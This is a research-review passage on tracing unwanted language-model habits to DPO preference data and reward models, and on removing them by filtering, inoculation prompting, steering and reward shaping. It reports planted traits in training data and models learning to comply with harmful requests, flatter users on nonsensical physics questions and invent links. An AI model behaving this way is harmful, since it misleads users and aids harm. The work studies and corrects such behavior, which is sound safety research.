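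In many Dolci pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company that did the research, gives an example in which the user asks for help finding a drug dealer in a fictional world without ethics. The prompt version also found narrower patterns. Some preferred responses praised users for confused questions about physics, and others gave long lists of links on sensitive subjects. One cluster was comic fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and their flatulence kills the fish.

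Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to increase flattery in general, but the usual tests showed almost no change. Flattery increased only on pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions, which those tests didn't include.

### Four ways to take a feature out

Filtering is the simplest of the four interventions. Developers either drop the pairs in which the feature seems to explain the preference, or keep them and leave the words that make up the feature out of the loss.

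Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted feature. For a deliberately planted habit of using the word "goblin", the instruction told the model to use it three to six times as a metaphor. Because the instruction already makes the word likely, training raises its probability less. Developers remove the instruction after training, and the model should show less of the habit than if it had been trained without the instruction.

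Activation steering does the same thing inside the network. Bhalla and colleagues average the model's internal states over responses with a trait and subtract the average over neutral responses, which gives a direction that represents the trait. During training they add this direction to the internal state, which makes the trait more likely without changing any parameters. They do this to prevent the trait from appearing after training, when the steering is turned off.

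Reward shaping changes the loss directly. Let $s(y)$ be a score for how strongly a response shows the feature, for example how far its internal states point in the trait's direction. The DPO loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)] + \lambda\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

Suppose two responses differ only in that one includes a goblin, and that one wins 73% of the time. The log-odds of it winning are then about 1, and ordinary DPO moves the policy until the first term equals 1 in favour of the goblin. If the second term contributes 1, the loss is lowest when the policy has no preference. If it contributes 2, the policy learns to avoid goblins. With a negative $\lambda$, the model learns more of a feature than it would from the data alone.

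### Five planted traits

To test the interventions on traits with a known cause, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits, one at a time, in the training data of Llama 3.1 8B: goblin metaphors, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding a position on contested questions. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning responses and replaced 13,680 preference pairs, about 5% of the total. In each new pair, the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one answered the same prompt neutrally.

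The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, even on unrelated subjects. If it had only copied the altered examples, the rate would have been closer to 5%, so the preference pairs probably amplified the habit.

The interventions, applied only during DPO, substantially reduced the planted traits. Prompting, steering and reward shaping worked fairly consistently, though the size of the reduction varied with the trait. When a user asked for an explanation of the disease sarcoidosis for a five-year-old, the goblin model described sneaky goblins making clumps in the lungs. The model trained with reward shaping compared the clumps to balls of cotton.

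Leaving out individual words worked less well against the four traits other than goblins. Cheerfulness and formality depend on the tone of a whole response, so removing the most cheerful words still leaves plenty of cheerfulness to learn from. Poor detection probably wasn't the reason, because the trait directions separated responses with and without each trait almost perfectly.

Goodfire reports that the corrected goblin models still improved on general tests compared with the model before DPO. Stronger reward shaping can reduce accuracy, however. In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues reversed the sign of the correction to make a model more playful. As they raised the strength from 1 to 32, the loss in average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks grew from 0.3 to 10.7 percentage points, and the model could hardly solve logic puzzles. When they encouraged a poetic style only in the 2.4%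 of pairs that contained creative writing, average accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary DPO, even at a strength of 64.

The planted traits were an easy case because the researchers knew what to look for and the label favoured the trait in every altered pair.

### Habits already in the data

Compliance with harmful requests is a harder test because nobody added it on purpose. For each model, the table gives the percentage of harmful responses across several safety tests, then the percentage of harmless requests answered on one benchmark. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs that most favoured compliance over refusal, and reward shaping used a score for refusal. The largest model was trained on a different preference dataset, from the Tülu 3 project.

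| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7, 88.8 | 21.7, 98.8 | 15.6, 96.0 | 4.0, 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0, 89.6 | 13.2, 98.0 | 5.8, 93.2 | 1.4, 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0, 90.0 | 14.3, 100.0 | 5.1, 97.6 | 3.4, 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4, 88.4 | 19.7, 97.6 | 5.0, 94.0 | 0.3, 85.6 |

Both interventions kept accuracy on reasoning tasks within about one point of ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping because it gave the fewest harmful responses. But with reward shaping, three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than they had before DPO, so filtering looks like the better compromise for most purposes. The table shows the best setting of each intervention, which probably overstates how well both work.

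Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement here. Steering towards refusal on the preferred responses had mixed results, and afterwards the refusal direction had less influence on the model's behaviour. Steering worked better on the rejected responses, where it was meant to account for refusals that the labels marked as worse. On the 70-billion-parameter model, this cut harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for steering on the preferred responses.

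Bhalla and colleagues also tried to reverse the model's increased use of bold text, dashes, emoji, tables and horizontal rules after training on Dolci. Token filtering and reward shaping came closest to restoring the earlier rates, usually with little loss of accuracy, but an intervention against one kind of formatting often also reduced the others. Interventions that used scores from single autoencoder features were more selective but removed less formatting overall.

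The narrow habits proved the most stubborn:

| Habit | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark from a description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Fan-fiction clichés, average rating | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented links in answers to 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for physics questions, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

The filter removed nearly 10,000 pairs, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it undid just 15% of the increase. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these habits are combinations of concepts, such as flattery and physics, which a correction aimed at a single concept can't isolate. The larger cluster of fan fiction in the fine-tuning data suggests that the remaining data may also have encouraged the same habits.

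### Tracing a habit to its examples

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* started from a fault in a finished model, OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests before DPO. Afterwards, it complied with them if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, but otherwise still refused.

The researchers collected 150 such requests and ran the model's responses from before and after DPO through the pre-DPO model. The average difference in internal state gave them a direction for the new behaviour, known as a probe. They then calculated the difference in internal state between the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely it matched the probe. The top-ranked pairs were ones whose preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request, often one with detailed instructions on tone and format.

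They retrained the model on edited versions of the 378,000 pairs and tested it on 120 real user prompts:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove responses from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs didn't make the model worse at school mathematics or instruction following, or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Swapping the labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, ranking with the probe worked better than ranking with a language model or with gradients, at about a tenth of the cost. The other two methods worked better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

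This is good evidence that the flagged pairs helped cause the harmful responses, because the researchers changed only the data and retrained from the same starting point. Some harmful responses remained, so the flagged pairs weren't the only cause. The ranking may have missed other pairs that contributed.

### Correcting the reward model

When developers use a separate reward model, they can correct its score without touching the preference data. Fein and colleagues call their method mechanistic reward shaping. To find a direction for length, they took the reward model's internal state for padded correct answers and subtracted the state for concise answers to the same questions, on average. If $u$ is this direction, scaled to length one, and $h$ is the internal state for a new response, the corrected state is

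$$h' = h - \alpha\,(u \cdot h)\,u$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this removes everything that lies along $u$. A reward model usually calculates its score as $r = v \cdot h + b$, where $v$ and $b$ are fixed after training. The corrected score is then

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(v \cdot u)(u \cdot h)$$

In this case the method also subtracts a feature score from the reward. The factor $v \cdot u$ is positive if the reward model rewards length along this direction and negative if it penalises length, so the same formula can correct either bias.

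On a broad set of responses, the correction cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the old DeBERTa model. In a newer model that had penalised padded answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt less. After the correction, each scored direct answers higher on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it didn't. The correction also significantly reduced the bias towards answers in a particular position in three of the models.

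Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections and between 69.3% and 70.1% after them. Fein and colleagues conclude that the corrections do no significant harm. Their statistical test is less reassuring than the measured losses, because it allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

Some directions also carry useful information. In a separate test, completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Sycophancy was even harder to remove. Fein and colleagues found no way to reduce agreement with a user's wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with correct ones or some other benefit. They expect that a preference for particular models' writing styles will also be hard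 to remove with this method.

They used the corrected scores to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt, but didn't train a policy on them. On school mathematics, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. As in Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N tests, this length bias came entirely from the score.

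### Someone has to name the feature

Each of these corrections needs a description of the unwanted feature. Fein and colleagues had to write pairs of answers that differed in length or in how much doubt they expressed, and the planted traits were already defined. The researchers who built the OLMo 2 probe took its 150 requests from a pool of 8,000 that they had generated to look for harmful compliance. OpenAI could compare scores for goblins only after someone had noticed the goblins.

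The autoencoder search comes closest to an exception. Ai2 (2026), the Allen Institute's account of how Goodfire used its data, stresses that the search found the pond stories without anyone first defining them as a behaviour to monitor. But someone still had to look through the results and decide that the stories were unwanted. The 814 feature groups and 512 clusters make about 417,000 combinations, so people read only those the software ranks highest. They could easily miss a habit without an obvious name, such as a slightly unusual rhythm.

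The search also requires access to the training data. Ai2 publishes its preference pairs, training recipes and intermediate models, so Goodfire could change one part of the process and measure the effect. Murray and colleagues' tool for tracing habits to fine-tuning examples depended on similar openness. A search before training also can't cover responses the model writes later, during reinforcement learning, though Goodfire plans to extend the method to such runs.

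### What a successful removal proves

If a habit disappears when developers remove the examples that favour it, the habit came from the training signal. Rewarding whole responses may still have contributed, because removing the examples works whether raters liked the feature itself or it merely accompanied something they liked. The table shows the expected result of each remedy if it worked perfectly.

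| Cause of the habit | Remove the examples that favour it | Penalise the feature | Give finer credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score favours the feature itself | Habit disappears | Habit disappears | Habit remains |
| The feature accompanies something the score favours | Habit disappears | Habit disappears | Habit mostly disappears |
| Chance or the update rule | Little change | Habit disappears | Habit mostly disappears |

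A penalty reduces a behavior whatever caused it, so its success is the weakest evidence about the cause. Reward shaping cut Llama's rate of harmful responses to 4.0%, below the 15.7% before DPO, so it must have added a preference for refusal as well as cancelling the preference for compliance. Filtering brought the rate back to 15.6%, which is better evidence that the removed pairs had caused the increase.

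The planted traits can't distinguish between the first two rows of the table. The researchers made each trait the systematic difference between the two responses, so exact credit would have reinforced it too. The same is probably true of OLMo 2's compliance. If the labels favoured responses that kept to a word limit, refusals would rarely have qualified, so complying was part of what earned the preference.

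Token filtering blurs the distinction between the two kinds of remedy. Leaving "goblin" out of the loss sets that word's coefficient to zero without changing the coefficients for the rest of the response, so it is a way of assigning finer credit by hand. Its success against goblins is therefore consistent with either uniform credit or the signal being the cause.

All the retraining experiments here used DPO on a fixed set of pairs. None tested reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Karpathy's objection applies most directly to that kind of training, and the score there has no style term to remove. If a useless phrase spread anyway, developers could still suppress it with a penalty, but doing so would not reveal why it had spread.
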